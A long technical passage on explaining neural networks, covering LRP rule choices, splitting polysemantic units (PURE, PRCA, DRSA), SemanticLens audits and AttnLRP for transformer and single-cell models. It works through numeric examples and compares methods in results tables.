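Negative shares can keep maps distinct, but they also make them noisier. Suppose every neuron has an activation of 1, made up of a contribution of 2 from one neuron below and −1 from the other. Under the basic rule, a starting relevance of (1, 0) becomes (2, −1), then (5, −4), then (14, −13). A starting relevance of (0, 1) ends as (−13, 14). The two maps remain different and each adds up to 1, but the individual scores are much larger in magnitude than the activation they explain.

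Gibaru and Nyiri measured both sides of this trade-off on VGG-16, using one rule throughout the network. For 50 photographs, they calculated the rank correlation between the maps for the two highest-scoring classes, ignoring signs. A value of 1 means both maps rank the pixels identically. On another 200 photographs, they blurred patches in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least. The difference between the two effects on the class score measures faithfulness, and higher is better.

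| Rule | Correlation between two classes | Faithfulness | Relevance on the animal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.76 | 0.053 | 73.6 |
| Positive-only | 1.00 | 0.431 | 81.6 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 1.00 | 0.431 | 85.5 |
| Random map | – | −0.001 | 57.7 |

The basic rule was the only one that clearly distinguished the classes, but its faithfulness was barely better than chance. Half of its relevance was negative and alternated with positive relevance from pixel to pixel, so much of it cancelled within each patch. The other two rules ordered the patches far better but gave both classes the same ranking of pixels. Gibaru and Nyiri note that their faithfulness test gives higher scores to maps that cover the object, so it hardly lowers the score of a map that doesn't depend on the class.

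Allowing some negative shares doesn't solve the problem, since the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 also had a correlation of 1.00. Sixt and colleagues found that α = 5 and β = 4 converged less on VGG-16 but gave noisier maps. It therefore makes sense to compare channels using maps from both a smooth and a signed rule, since a difference that appears under both is less likely to come from either rule.

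### Subtracting a second map

Contrastive methods remove what two maps have in common. Sixt and colleagues describe a version of LRP by Gu and colleagues (2018) that computes one map for the chosen class and another for all other classes together. It scales each map so that its scores add to 1, subtracts the second from the first, and keeps the positive values.

In the two-neuron example, subtracting (0.496, 0.504) from (0.504, 0.496) leaves (0.008, −0.008). Stretching the colour scale makes this difference visible and correctly shows that the first input matters more to the first neuron. But after ten layers the difference would be about 0.0000001, close to the rounding error of single-precision numbers.

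Gu and colleagues attribute LRP's lack of class sensitivity to how it handles ReLUs and pooling. Sixt and colleagues reject this explanation and conclude that subtraction does not remove the underlying convergence. They conclude the same about contrastive Excitation Backpropagation, which introduces negative values only in the final layer.

Subtracting one channel's map from another's could still be useful when both channels are in the same layer. The result would show which pixels matter more to one channel than to the other, but omit pixels that matter equally to both. It would also depend on which channel is used for comparison, so it can't replace either channel's own map.

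### Different ways to write the same network

As the worked example with an inserted layer showed, LRP can give different maps for networks that compute the same function. Batch normalisation causes this problem in practice. During training it standardises a convolution's output. Afterwards it only multiplies by one constant and adds another, so a program can merge it into the convolution's weights without changing any prediction.

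Suppose two inputs, both equal to 1, have weights of 1 and −3, so their weighted sum is −2. Batch normalisation then multiplies this by −1, so the output is 2. The second input raised the output and the first lowered it. After the batch normalisation is merged into the weights, they become −1 and 3, and the positive-only rule correctly assigns all the relevance to the second input.

If the two steps remain separate, the relevance of 2 first passes to the intermediate total of −2. The positive-only rule then gives all of it to the first input, which is the only one that contributes positively to that total, even though this input lowered the output. The basic rule gives −1 and 3 whether or not the steps are merged. This is a good reason to merge the steps first, as the example code for zennit-crp does.

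Newer architectures require more such choices. In ConvNeXt-Tiny, some additions combine two negative values, so the positive-only rule has no positive contributions to pass relevance to. Gibaru and Nyiri found that a median of 45 percent of the output was lost at these additions. They restored conservation by letting the negative contributions share the relevance there. They also held the standard deviations in the network's normalisation layers constant, so the basic rule no longer matched gradient times input, and the rank correlation between the two was only 0.12.

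### Changing the map but not the output

Someone can also exploit this freedom deliberately. Sarpong and Commey cite work showing that adversarial changes can produce arbitrary maps while the prediction stays almost the same. One way is to alter the photograph slightly, because with the basic rule a tiny change can switch a neuron off and reverse the sign of an input's relevance, as in the earlier example with x₂.

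The positive-only rule avoids this jump at a ReLU but not at a max-pooling step, where the stronger of two stripes receives all the relevance. If their activations are 5 and 4.99, raising the second to 5.01 changes the output by only 0.01 but moves all the relevance to the second stripe.

Gibaru and Nyiri added tiny random noise to photographs. The noise switched 176 of VGG-16's 13.6 million ReLUs on or off and changed which input was largest in 2,785 max-pooling windows, but the positive-only map barely changed. Random noise is a weak test of whether the map can withstand an attack, because an attacker would choose the changes that affect the map most.

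Altering the network can also change the map. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal in every photograph in a dataset. The functions y = x₁ and y = 6x₁ − 5x₂ then have the same output on all of them. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the basic rule gives relevances of (1, 0) for the first function and (6, −5) for the second. Both maps are accurate, since the second function does use x₂. A network's owner could therefore change the map an auditor sees without changing any prediction in the dataset. Testing the network on inputs where x₁ and x₂ differ would reveal the change.

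Grad-CAM shares this weakness with LRP. Sixt and colleagues cite Viering and colleagues (2019), who could alter Grad-CAM's explanations arbitrarily by changing the architecture only slightly.

### Deriving the rules from one principle

If the choice of rule affects the map this much, a principle for choosing one rule would be valuable. Deep Taylor Decomposition failed to provide one, and the two-player game of Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) still requires the user to choose an equilibrium.

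Gibaru and Nyiri use optimal transport, the mathematics of moving quantities efficiently from one place to another. They treat relevance as a flow from the output to the inputs and require the amount entering each hidden neuron to equal the amount leaving it. The user chooses a reference, such as the positive contributions from the forward pass, and the method selects the conserving flow whose proportions at each neuron are closest to those of the reference. Using positive contributions as the reference gives the positive-only rule, while using signed contributions gives the basic rule.

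The derivation proves that each reference leads to exactly one flow. But that flow has the same proportions as the reference, so choosing the reference amounts to choosing the rule. Gibaru and Nyiri state that their theorem doesn't identify a correct reference or guarantee a faithful map.

The same approach also leads to a new rule, Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation, which compares the amounts on each connection instead of the proportions at each neuron. Suppose an input contributes 1 to each of two hidden neurons, which then contribute 4 and 1 to an output of 5. The positive-only rule sends 4 units of relevance through the first neuron because the split depends only on the last step. The Sinkhorn rule balances both steps and sends 10/3 units through that neuron.

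The Sinkhorn rule also depends on how the network is written. Multiplying the first neuron's activation by 9 and dividing its outgoing weight by 9 leaves the function unchanged. The positive-only rule still sends 4 units through that neuron, but the Sinkhorn rule now sends 30/7. In the tests on VGG-16, the Sinkhorn rule had lower faithfulness (0.329) than the positive-only rule and took 22 seconds per photograph instead of 0.16. Its maps for two classes also had a correlation of 1.00, so it doesn't solve the convergence problem.

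More practically, the framework lets Gibaru and Nyiri calculate how much of each channel's relevance lies in a chosen region, whereas CRP maps one channel at a time. This takes one forward pass per region instead of one backward pass per channel, so their comparison of head, body and background took three forward passes for all 512 channels. The totals are exact for the chosen rule, but Gibaru and Nyiri caution that they are not a causal test of the channels.

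## Units with several meanings and concepts spread over many units

A map can correctly show what drove a channel on one photograph, but someone still has to decide what the channel represents in general. The usual assumption of one concept per channel makes this simpler, though Achtibat and colleagues themselves write that, in general, sets of filters encode concepts. Several filters may have learned nearly the same pattern, or a concept may be represented only by a mixture of channels.

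Achtibat and colleagues warn in their supplement that a network has far too many channels and connections for anyone to inspect by hand. They recommend starting with the higher layers, where channels tend to be more specialised, and suggest that grouping related channels and summarising them automatically could reduce the work.

### What happens to the maps

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things, rather than to several versions of one thing, such as green, red and halved apples. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku et al., 2024) describes neuron 1381 in a ResNet-50, which responds to both printed letters and orcas. On a photograph of an orca, the neuron's map may correctly mark the animal, but anyone who then names the neuron "orca" will misinterpret its activity on a photograph of a shop sign.

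One possible cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. Suppose a layer with two channels must represent fur, wheels and text. It could use activations of (2, 0) for fur, (0, 2) for wheels and (1, 1) for text. Later layers can separate the three as long as fur and wheels rarely occur in the same place, since weak activations for both would also add up to (1, 1). The first channel then responds to both fur and text, and text has no channel of its own.

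A concept spread over many channels is easy to miss when channels are ranked by relevance. Suppose ten channels for fur each have a relevance of 0.3, contributing 3 to a class score of 10, and five unrelated channels have a relevance of 0.5 each. A display of the top five channels would not show fur, although fur contributed more than those five channels together. Adding the ten fur maps would give the correct map for fur, but the user would need to know which ten to add.

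Channels that activate alike may belong together, but the button channels showed that they can still count for different classes. Achtibat and colleagues also found a group of four channels for dogs' legs in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16. Judging by the examples, channel 328 relates to long, bright fur, 282 to short, bright fur, 139 to long, darker fur and 359 to short, darker fur. If so, channel 139 should matter most for a brown, long-haired dog, but the supplement singles out channels 282 and 359, both supposedly for short hair. Unless the captions contain an error, the network doesn't divide dogs' legs by colour and hair length as neatly as these descriptions imply.

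### Splitting a unit by its inputs

PURE, short for Purifying Representations, splits a polysemantic unit into several "virtual" units. It assumes that each meaning reaches the unit through a different set of units in the layer below.

For each neuron, the program finds the 100 images that activate it most. On each image, it computes how much every unit i in the layer below contributed to the activation aₖ of neuron k:

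Rᵢ = aᵢ · ∂aₖ/∂aᵢ

This is gradient times input, applied to a hidden layer. The calculation stops at the next layer down.

Suppose a neuron receives input from three lower-layer channels, which respond to smooth curves, white patches and thin strokes. The channels might contribute (4, 3, 0) and (3, 4, 1) to its activation on two photographs of orcas, and (0, 1, 5) and (1, 0, 6) on two photographs of letters. The activation is between 6 and 8 on all four, so only the contributions distinguish orcas from letters.

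The program groups the lists of contributions with k-means clustering, which repeatedly assigns each list to the nearest cluster centre and then moves each centre to the average of its members. Here the centres are (3.5, 3.5, 0.5) for the orcas and (0.5, 0.5, 5.5) for the letters. A new photograph with contributions of (3, 2, 1) is much closer to the orca centre, so the program assigns it to the virtual orca neuron.

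PURE leaves the neuron's pixel map unchanged. It changes which example images accompany the map, so a person can choose a name that fits the photograph. But PURE assigns each photograph to only one virtual neuron, even if the photograph contains both an orca and letters.

Dreyer and colleagues tested PURE on the second-to-last layer of ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. They used CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, to measure how similar the cropped example images were. CLIP converts images with similar content into similar lists of numbers, so a good split should produce small distances within each cluster and large distances between clusters.

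PURE separated the images better than an earlier method that clusters them by the activations of the neuron's own layer, in all three networks and for two to five clusters. This is probably because a layer's activations depend on everything in the photograph, whereas the contributions include only what fed into the neuron. For a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon, the layer's activations also change when an aeroplane or a boat appears. PURE did almost as well as clustering the crops directly with DINOv2, another large image model.

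Splitting noticeably helped a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons in ResNet-50 by the CLIP measure, so most seem to have one main meaning. But Dreyer and colleagues drew five neurons at random and considered three of them polysemantic. Five neurons are too few for an estimate, and the number of polysemantic neurons also depends on how different two patterns must be to count as separate meanings.

K-means always returns the requested number of clusters, whether or not the neuron has that many meanings. One of the five random neurons seemed to have three meanings, so two clusters did not separate them properly. The clusters can also correspond to object classes instead of meanings. For neuron 614, many of the top images showed lacewings, and the contributions for those images were so alike that they distorted the split.

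CLIP can also be wrong. Neuron 271 seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP separates the windmills from the dogs, so a method that correctly kept them together would score worse. A stronger test would be to switch off the lower-layer units behind one cluster and check whether the neuron stopped responding to that meaning but kept responding to the other.

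### Whether the class already separates the meanings

A defender of CRP could reply that conditioning on a class makes such splitting unnecessary. If neuron 1381 helps the network recognise both orcas and menus, its examples for the class "killer whale" should show orcas and its examples for "menu" should show letters.

This works if the meanings serve different classes and the examples for each class come only from photographs of that class. If the examples can come from any photograph, it can fail even when the meanings serve different classes. PURE tests the layer just before a ResNet's averaging step, where each channel has a single weight for each class. Under the basic rule, a channel's total relevance for "killer whale" is this weight times its average activation. If the weight is positive, ranking the whole dataset by relevance for "killer whale" gives the same order as ranking it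 by summed activation, so the photographs of letters rank just as high.

For the same reason, on a poster with an orca above some text, the channel's map for "killer whale" still marks both.

Conditioning on a class also fails to separate a channel's two meanings when both are evidence for that class. Suppose a channel responds to basketballs and to the painted lines on a court. Its example images for the class "basketball" will mix balls and lines, and its map will highlight both in a photograph that contains them. PURE could still divide the example images if the balls and lines activated the channel through different lower-layer units.

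### Learning directions from relevance

Splitting individual units doesn't help with a concept that many channels share. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) therefore look for directions, which are weighted mixtures of channels, instead of single channels. A subspace is a set of such directions.

They insert a virtual layer that rotates the activations into new coordinates and then rotates them back. The two rotations cancel, so the network's output stays the same, but LRP can now assign relevance to the new coordinates. For a direction u of length 1, the relevance is

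R = (u · a)(u · c)

Here a lists the channels' activations, c lists each channel's relevance divided by its activation, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the ten fur channels each have an activation of 1 and a relevance of 0.3, the direction u that weights them equally has u · a = 3.16 and u · c = 0.95. Its relevance is their product, 3, so one map for this direction shows all of the fur's relevance that was split across ten weak maps.

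Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) finds the direction with the highest average relevance over a set of images. It resembles principal component analysis (PCA), which in the version used here finds the direction along which the activations are largest on average. PCA can therefore select a strong pattern that the network does not use. PRCA is meant to avoid this by taking c into account.

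The direction with the most relevance can include a channel that has no relevance itself. Suppose one channel has an activation of 5 and no relevance, and another has an activation of 1 and a relevance of 2. The activations are then a = (5, 1), and dividing relevance by activation gives c = (0, 2). The direction with the most relevance is about (0.63, 0.77), which includes much of the first channel. Its relevance is 6.1, about three times the total, and the direction at right angles to it has a relevance of −4.1. These still sum to 2, so the method conserves relevance, but maximising relevance can favour a direction that leaves counter-evidence in the other directions.

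To test PRCA, Chormai and colleagues kept only one direction's relevance and traced it to the pixels. They then removed patches of the photograph in order of relevance, filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels, and measured how quickly the class score fell, with lower numbers meaning a faster fall. On VGG-16, PRCA scored 5.36, the most relevant single channel 7.67, PCA 7.92 and a random direction 9.28. The ordinary LRP map, which uses the whole layer, scored 5.97, slightly worse than the single PRCA direction. They suggest that negative signals in the full map hide some mildly relevant features, which fits the example above.

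PRCA scored best among the single directions in every test, but the margins varied. On a ResNet18 trained to recognise places, it scored 3.80 and the best channel scored 3.98. With standard errors of up to 0.42, this difference is too small to mean much.

Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) instead divides the layer into several subspaces, four in the main experiments. For each class, Chormai and colleagues took 500 training images and recorded the activations and values of c at 20 random positions in each image. The program starts with a random rotation and adjusts it step by step to increase a score. The score gives more weight to the images on which each subspace is most relevant, so the subspaces tend to specialise. It also gives more weight to the least relevant subspace, so that none ends up with almost no relevance.

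For the class "basketball" in a VGG-16, the four maps marked the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. The user chose the number of maps in advance, and people added these descriptions afterwards, as they do for channels.

The DRSA test removes the top patches from all four maps at each step. The table compares ways of dividing the layer, with LRP as the attribution method in every case.

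| Division into four parts | VGG-16 | NFNet-F0 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary LRP map) | 5.97 | 3.75 | 3.60 |
| Random subspaces | 4.07 | 3.39 | 3.23 |
| Channels matched to labelled concepts | 3.36 | – | – |
| Directions learned from labelled concepts | – | – | 2.57 |
| Subspaces learned from activations only | 3.20 | 1.96 | 2.40 |
| DRSA | 2.81 | 1.96 | 2.16 |

Random subspaces score better than the ordinary map, so the fairest comparison is among the different ways of choosing subspaces. DRSA did best on VGG-16 and tied with the activation-only version on NFNet-F0, a newer convolutional network. Its lead on ResNet18 is again within the margin of error. Learning the directions therefore seems to help more consistently than using relevance to learn them.

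Maps score well on this test when they mark different places. If two subspaces represented the colour and the shape of the same ball, their maps would overlap and score poorly, even though the subspaces would separate colour from shape, which an ordinary heatmap can't do. The test also doesn't measure whether people understand a subspace better than a channel. In VGG-16, each subspace has 128 dimensions, so it could easily represent several concepts.

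### Concept vectors and sparse autoencoders

Relevance can also pass through directions that come from another method. Interpretable Basis Decomposition (IBD) uses labelled images to learn one direction, or concept vector, for each concept. The table lists these as directions learned from labelled concepts, with a score of 2.57 on ResNet18. They have names from the start, but they cover only concepts with labelled images.

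Concept vectors are usually not at right angles, so a program has to split the activations among all of them at once. Suppose fur has the direction (1, 0) and text has (0.6, 0.8). The activations (1.6, 0.8) are the sum of one unit of each. If c = (1, 2), the total relevance is 3.2, of which fur contributes 1 and text 2.2. Applying the formula for R to each direction separately would give 1.6 for fur and 3.5 for text, because it counts their overlap twice.

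A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns directions in a layer's activation space without labels. It converts the layer's activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and then reconstructs the activations from them. In principle this addresses both problems, since two meanings that share a channel can become separate features, and one feature can combine many channels.

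LRP can treat the reconstruction as an ordinary layer. Suppose a channel has an activation of 5 and a relevance of 2. If one feature contributes 3 to the reconstruction, another contributes 1, and the remaining 1 is reconstruction error, the basic rule assigns them relevances of 1.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The error's share belongs to no feature, so a large share means the features miss much of what the prediction depended on. To get a pixel map for a feature, LRP continues backward through the step that computed the feature from the channels, as it would for a neuron.

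*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) notes that example images and relevance scores are also available for such features. It suggests only that directions may be less prone to redundancy and polysemanticity than neurons, and its own analysis uses neurons. PURE and DRSA give some evidence that channels are not the best units for explanation, but their tests used CLIP distances and patch removal. To show that learned features are easier to explain, a study would need people to predict how features and neurons in the same network behave.

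### Cataloguing a whole network

SemanticLens lets users search and audit all the units in a network without inspecting each one. For each unit, it collects the images that activate it most and uses CRP to crop out parts whose relevance is below 1 percent of the maximum. It then converts each crop into a list of numbers with a model such as CLIP and averages these lists into a single one for the unit, called an embedding. About 30 images per unit were enough for stable averages on ImageNet. For vision transformers, where CRP was not available, SemanticLens crops the images using enlarged activation grids.

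CLIP also converts text into embeddings, so a user can search the network for "watermark" or "band-aid". The program measures the cosine similarity between the text and each unit, then subtracts the unit's similarity to an empty phrase. If one unit scores 0.30 for "watermark" and 0.24 for the empty phrase, and another scores 0.28 and 0.15, the second is the better match because its difference is 0.13 rather than 0.06. To label units automatically, the program picks the best match from a list of names, or none if every similarity is too low. To compare two networks, it finds each unit's closest counterpart in the other network and averages the similarities.

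For an audit, the user lists concepts the network should rely on and concepts it shouldn't. In the melanoma example, the acceptable concepts come from the ABCDE rule, which doctors use to judge a mole by features such as its asymmetry, border and colour. The program compares every unit with both lists. Units that match neither are unexpected, and a person examines them. An unwanted concept may be present in the network but hardly used, so the user then checks CRP's relevance scores to see which suspicious units contributed to a given prediction.

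The averaging can lower the search ranking of polysemantic units. Suppose orcas have the embedding (1, 0) and letters have (0, 1). A unit that responds equally to both gets (0.5, 0.5), with a similarity of 0.71 to each. A search for "orca" would rank this unit below one with a similarity of 0.8, even if both respond equally strongly to orcas. SemanticLens has a polysemanticity score that can flag such units, and PURE's clusters could provide a separate embedding for each meaning.

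The catalogue also depends on whether CLIP groups images as the network does. For a unit like neuron 271, the catalogue might list dogs and windmills but miss the triangles. An auditor could then mistake the unit for a legitimate dog detector, although it responds to any triangular shape.

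## Transformer and language-model units

The LRP rules described so far assume that a network multiplies its activations by fixed weights. Transformers, which underlie current language models and many image classifiers, also multiply activations by other activations. Tracing a transformer unit back to the input therefore requires additional rules.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts with a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. Each layer updates these lists in two steps. The attention step moves information between tokens. It computes a query, a key and a value for every token, and scores each pair of tokens by multiplying one token's query by the other's key. The softmax function turns each token's scores into positive attention weights that add up to 1. Each token then receives the sum of the values, each multiplied by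 its attention weight. The feed-forward step processes each token separately, using a hidden layer of neurons with ReLU or a smoother function such as GELU. Both steps add their result to the token's list.

A feed-forward neuron applies the same weights at every token and has one activation per token, so it resembles a channel. A unit map starts at one token, usually the one where the neuron is most active. In models that generate text from left to right, only this token and the ones before it can receive relevance.

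### Where the earlier rules fail

Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, which gives 2. The basic rule needs one factor to be a fixed weight. Treating the attention weight as fixed assigns all 2 units to the value, and treating the value as fixed assigns all 2 to the attention weight. A program that does both turns 2 units of relevance into 4. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, prove that this doubling happens in general, and report that two early adaptations of LRP had the problem. (Achtibat also led the work on CRP.)

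Softmax causes a different difficulty, because raising one token's score lowers the attention weights of all the others. It also has a nonzero output when every input is zero. For example, two scores of 0 give two attention weights of 0.5. LRP divides an output among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, and here there are no contributions to use.

Layer normalisation divides a token's numbers by a measure of their overall size. One common version divides by the root mean square, which for (1, 7) is 5, so the result is (0.2, 1.4). Doubling both inputs also doubles the divisor and leaves the result unchanged. Because of this, relevances computed as gradient times input add up to 0 instead of the output's value. For the second output, 1.4, they are −0.028 and 0.028. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) derives the loss of relevance for the version that also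 subtracts the mean. With typical settings, only about a millionth of the relevance gets through.

### Holding the attention weights fixed

Ali and colleagues solve both problems by treating the attention weights and the divisor as constants during the backward pass. The attention step then becomes a linear layer, so the basic rule applies. In the example, the value gets the full 2 units and the attention weight gets none. The method is easy to program because it only requires marking these quantities as constants and computing gradient times input.

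They tested it by replacing every token of a text with a placeholder, restoring the tokens in order of relevance and recording the probability of the correct class (higher is better). On short film reviews from the SST-2 dataset, the average probability was 0.847 for gradient times input, 0.855 with only the attention weights fixed, 0.907 with only the divisor fixed and 0.908 with both fixed. On longer reviews from IMDB, fixing only the attention weights scored slightly lower than gradient times input (0.911 against 0.920), while fixing both scored 0.939. Most of the improvement therefore came from fixing the normalisation divisor.

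With the attention weights fixed, the map shows which tokens supplied the information but not why the model attended to them. Queries and keys receive no relevance, so the method can't explain a unit that affects the output only through the attention weights.

### The rules of AttnLRP

AttnLRP divides the relevance of a product equally between its factors, so the attention weight of 0.5 and the value of 4 get 1 each. Achtibat and colleagues justify this with Shapley values. If zero stands for a missing factor, the product is zero unless both are present, so neither deserves more credit. When an output O is the sum of several products of attention weights Aᵢ and values Vᵢ, the rule first divides the relevance R among the products and then halves each share:

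R(Aᵢ) = R(Vᵢ) = AᵢVᵢ / (2 · O) · R

Value vectors in real models have many entries, and an attention weight's relevance is the sum of its shares from all of them. Halving the relevance at each multiplication restores conservation, but the shares in a longer product depend on how the program groups the factors. For x · y · z, multiplying x and y first gives them a quarter of the relevance each and z half, whereas multiplying y and z first gives x half.

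For softmax, AttnLRP uses a linear approximation at the current scores. If xᵢ is a token's score, sᵢ its attention weight and R(sᵢ) the relevance of that weight, the score receives

R(xᵢ) = xᵢ · (R(sᵢ) − sᵢ · sum of R(sⱼ) over all tokens j)

The term in brackets compares the relevance of a token's attention weight with the share it would get if relevance were distributed in proportion to the weights. A constant term in the approximation absorbs the relevance that the scores don't receive. When all the scores are equal, their net relevance is zero and the constant absorbs the full amount, which seems reasonable because every token has the same attention weight.

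Earlier variants of LRP assigned all the relevance to the scores. A score of zero could then receive relevance, and the next step divided by that zero. Achtibat and colleagues show the effect using the language model LLaMA 2's answer to a question about Mount Everest. With AttnLRP, the relevances lay between −4 and 4, but two methods that enforce conservation at the softmax produced magnitudes of about 10¹⁵.

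Adding the same number to every attention score leaves the attention weights and the model's output unchanged, but under AttnLRP's softmax rule it changes the relevances, because the rule multiplies by the score xᵢ.

For normalisation, AttnLRP passes each output's relevance to the corresponding input unchanged, which amounts to holding the divisor constant as Ali and colleagues do. It also passes relevance unchanged through activation functions such as GELU. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early LRP implementations for transformers applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and not at the activation function. This omission affects the map of a feed-forward neuron. If the neuron's total input is 0.5, its GELU activation is 0.35, but gradient times input would distribute 0.43.

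### From a feed-forward neuron to the tokens

A small example with the text "cold January" shows the whole calculation. The embeddings are (4, 0) for "cold" and (0, 2) for "January", and the neuron under study is at "January". Going forward:

1. The attention step uses each token's first entry as its value, so the values are 4 and 0. The query of "January" is 2 and both keys are 1, which gives two scores of 2 and two attention weights of 0.5.
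2. The output of the attention step is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2. Adding this to the first entry at "January" gives (2, 2).
3. The root mean square is 2, so normalisation gives (1, 1).
4. The neuron multiplies these entries by 3 and 2 and adds them up, so its activation is 5.

The unit map starts with this 5. The basic rule assigns 3 to the first entry and 2 to the second, and normalisation leaves both unchanged. The 2 goes to the embedding of "January", which supplied the second entry. The 3 goes to the attention step and, within it, to the product of 0.5 and 4.

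With the attention weights fixed, all 3 units of relevance reach "cold" through its value. AttnLRP sends 1.5 to that value and 1.5 to the attention weight. The softmax rule converts the attention weight's share into 1.5 for the score of "cold" and −1.5 for the score of "January", since a higher score for "January" would have drawn attention away from "cold". Each score is the product of a query and a key, which split its relevance equally. The key of "cold" gets 0.75, bringing the token's total to 2.25. The query of "January" gets 0.75 from the score of "cold" and −0.75 from the score of "January", which cancel, and the key of "January" gets −0.75.

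| Rule for attention | Relevance of "cold" | Relevance of "January" | Absorbed at the softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights fixed | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| AttnLRP | 2.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 |

Deleting "cold" from the text would lower the activation from 5 to 2.83, a drop of 2.17. The drop is less than 3 because the divisor also falls, which strengthens the contribution of "January". AttnLRP comes close to the correct drop here only by luck. If both scores were 4 instead of 2, the activation and the attention weights would be the same, but AttnLRP would assign 3 to "cold". *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* is about such disagreements between relevance and the effect of leaving out one input.

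A real embedding has hundreds or thousands of entries, and LRP gives each a score. Readers can't interpret single entries, so the program adds up the scores for each token. As with channels, large positive and negative scores can cancel, leaving a total near zero.

Achtibat and colleagues computed maps of this kind for Phi-1.5, a small language model. They collected the sentences from Wikipedia summaries that most strongly activated neuron 3948 in layer 17 and traced the neuron's activation back to the tokens. The sentences mention cold weather, and the maps highlight words such as "coldest", "freezing" and "winter".

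When this type of neuron is active, the model adds a fixed vector, scaled by the activation, to the token's vector. Comparing the fixed vector with the model's vocabulary shows which next words the neuron makes more likely. For neuron 3948, these include "freezing", "Arctic" and "skiing". A neuron could respond to one topic and promote words about another, but here the token map and the promoted words match. This makes "coldness" a fairly safe name, though all the example sentences came from the top of the activation ranking.

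### Context and position

A score per token doesn't show how tokens interact. If a neuron responds to "not" followed by "good" but to neither word alone, its map may mark both words without showing that its response depends on the combination.

Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, measured the joint effects of genes in transformers that classify cells by gene activity. Some closely related types of blood cell share marker genes, which biologists use to identify cell types. Using an extension of LRP that follows relevance through groups of inputs, the researchers separated what two shared markers contributed alone from what they contributed together with other genes. The markers' contribution alone was close to zero for all four pairs of cell types, but their contribution with other genes was often substantial. An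 ordinary relevance map would hide this dependence on other genes because it gives each marker a single score.

Relevance maps can also hide the effect of a token's position. Some models add a position embedding to the token's embedding before the first layer. Suppose a neuron's activation of 5 consists of 2 from the word and 3 from its position at the start of the text. If LRP stops at the sum of the two embeddings, the word gets all 5, and a reader will probably conclude that the neuron responds to the word. Ali and colleagues stopped at this sum when they checked conservation. If the program instead scores only the word's own embedding, the map shows 2 and omits the 3 from position.

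Newer models, including LLaMA 2, usually encode position by rotating the queries and keys, so they have no separate position embeddings to receive relevance. Position then affects the neuron through the attention weights. Holding those weights fixed leaves this effect out of the relevance map, while AttnLRP mixes it into the word scores. The full title of *Revisiting LRP* (2025) calls positional attribution "the missing ingredient" in explaining transformers. Moving the same phrase to different places in a text and recording a neuron's activation would be a simple way to check whether position affects it.

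The single-cell study also shows why position can be hard to separate from content. One of its model families, Cell2Sentence, reads a cell as a list of gene names, ordered from most to least active. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues divided lists of 200 genes into ten sections and found that relevance was highest at the beginning and declined steadily. The models may favour early positions, or the most active genes may be more informative. The researchers say the pattern alone doesn't show that the models rely on a shortcut.

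### Tests of the token scores

The main tests of AttnLRP measure how well it explains a model's output in terms of its inputs. Achtibat and colleagues replaced tokens or image patches with zeros, once from most to least relevant and once in the reverse order, and recorded how the output score changed. The area between the two score curves measures faithfulness, and a larger area is better. They used 4,000 text samples for each LLaMA 2 test and 3,200 photographs for a vision transformer.

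They also gave two other language models questions with a passage that contained the answer, and checked how often the most relevant token was part of the correct answer. This check assumes that the model relied only on the answer's tokens in the passage, which they acknowledge isn't quite true.

| Method | Vision transformer | LLaMA 2, film reviews | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, answer found (%) | Flan-T5, answer found (%) |
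|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96 | 94 |
| Attention fixed, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50 | 91 |
| Attention fixed, gamma rule | 6.06 | – | – | – | – |
| Attention maps weighted by gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 91 | 94 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 68 | 10 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 56 | 60 |
| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 | 3 | 3 |

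On the vision transformer, nearly all of the improvement over the older method came from using the gamma rule in the linear layers. The new attention rules raised the score only from 6.06 to 6.19. On the language models, where both methods used the epsilon rule, AttnLRP clearly did better. Its advantage was largest on Mixtral, which also uses softmax to choose between several feed-forward blocks and multiplies activations within them. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the gap to these extra operations.

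The language models' maps showed little visible noise, so the gamma rule seemed unnecessary for them. The epsilon rule should also keep the maps of different neurons more distinct than a large γ would.

The comparison is less one-sided in the single-cell study, where Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ran the same kind of removal test on three models. Two of these are language models adapted to read lists of genes.

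| Method | Pythia, 410 million parameters | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | scGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention fixed | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| AttnLRP | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient times input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |

AttnLRP did slightly better on two models and worse on Gemma 2, and the researchers used whichever rule scored higher for each model. The differences are small, and the table gives no standard errors. In another model that predicts how a cell responds when a gene changes, switching between the rules in one component barely changed the order of the genes (rank correlations of 0.999 and 0.946). Both versions of LRP beat the gradient methods on all three models in the table, so the evidence for transformer-specific rules is stronger than the evidence for any particular attention rule.

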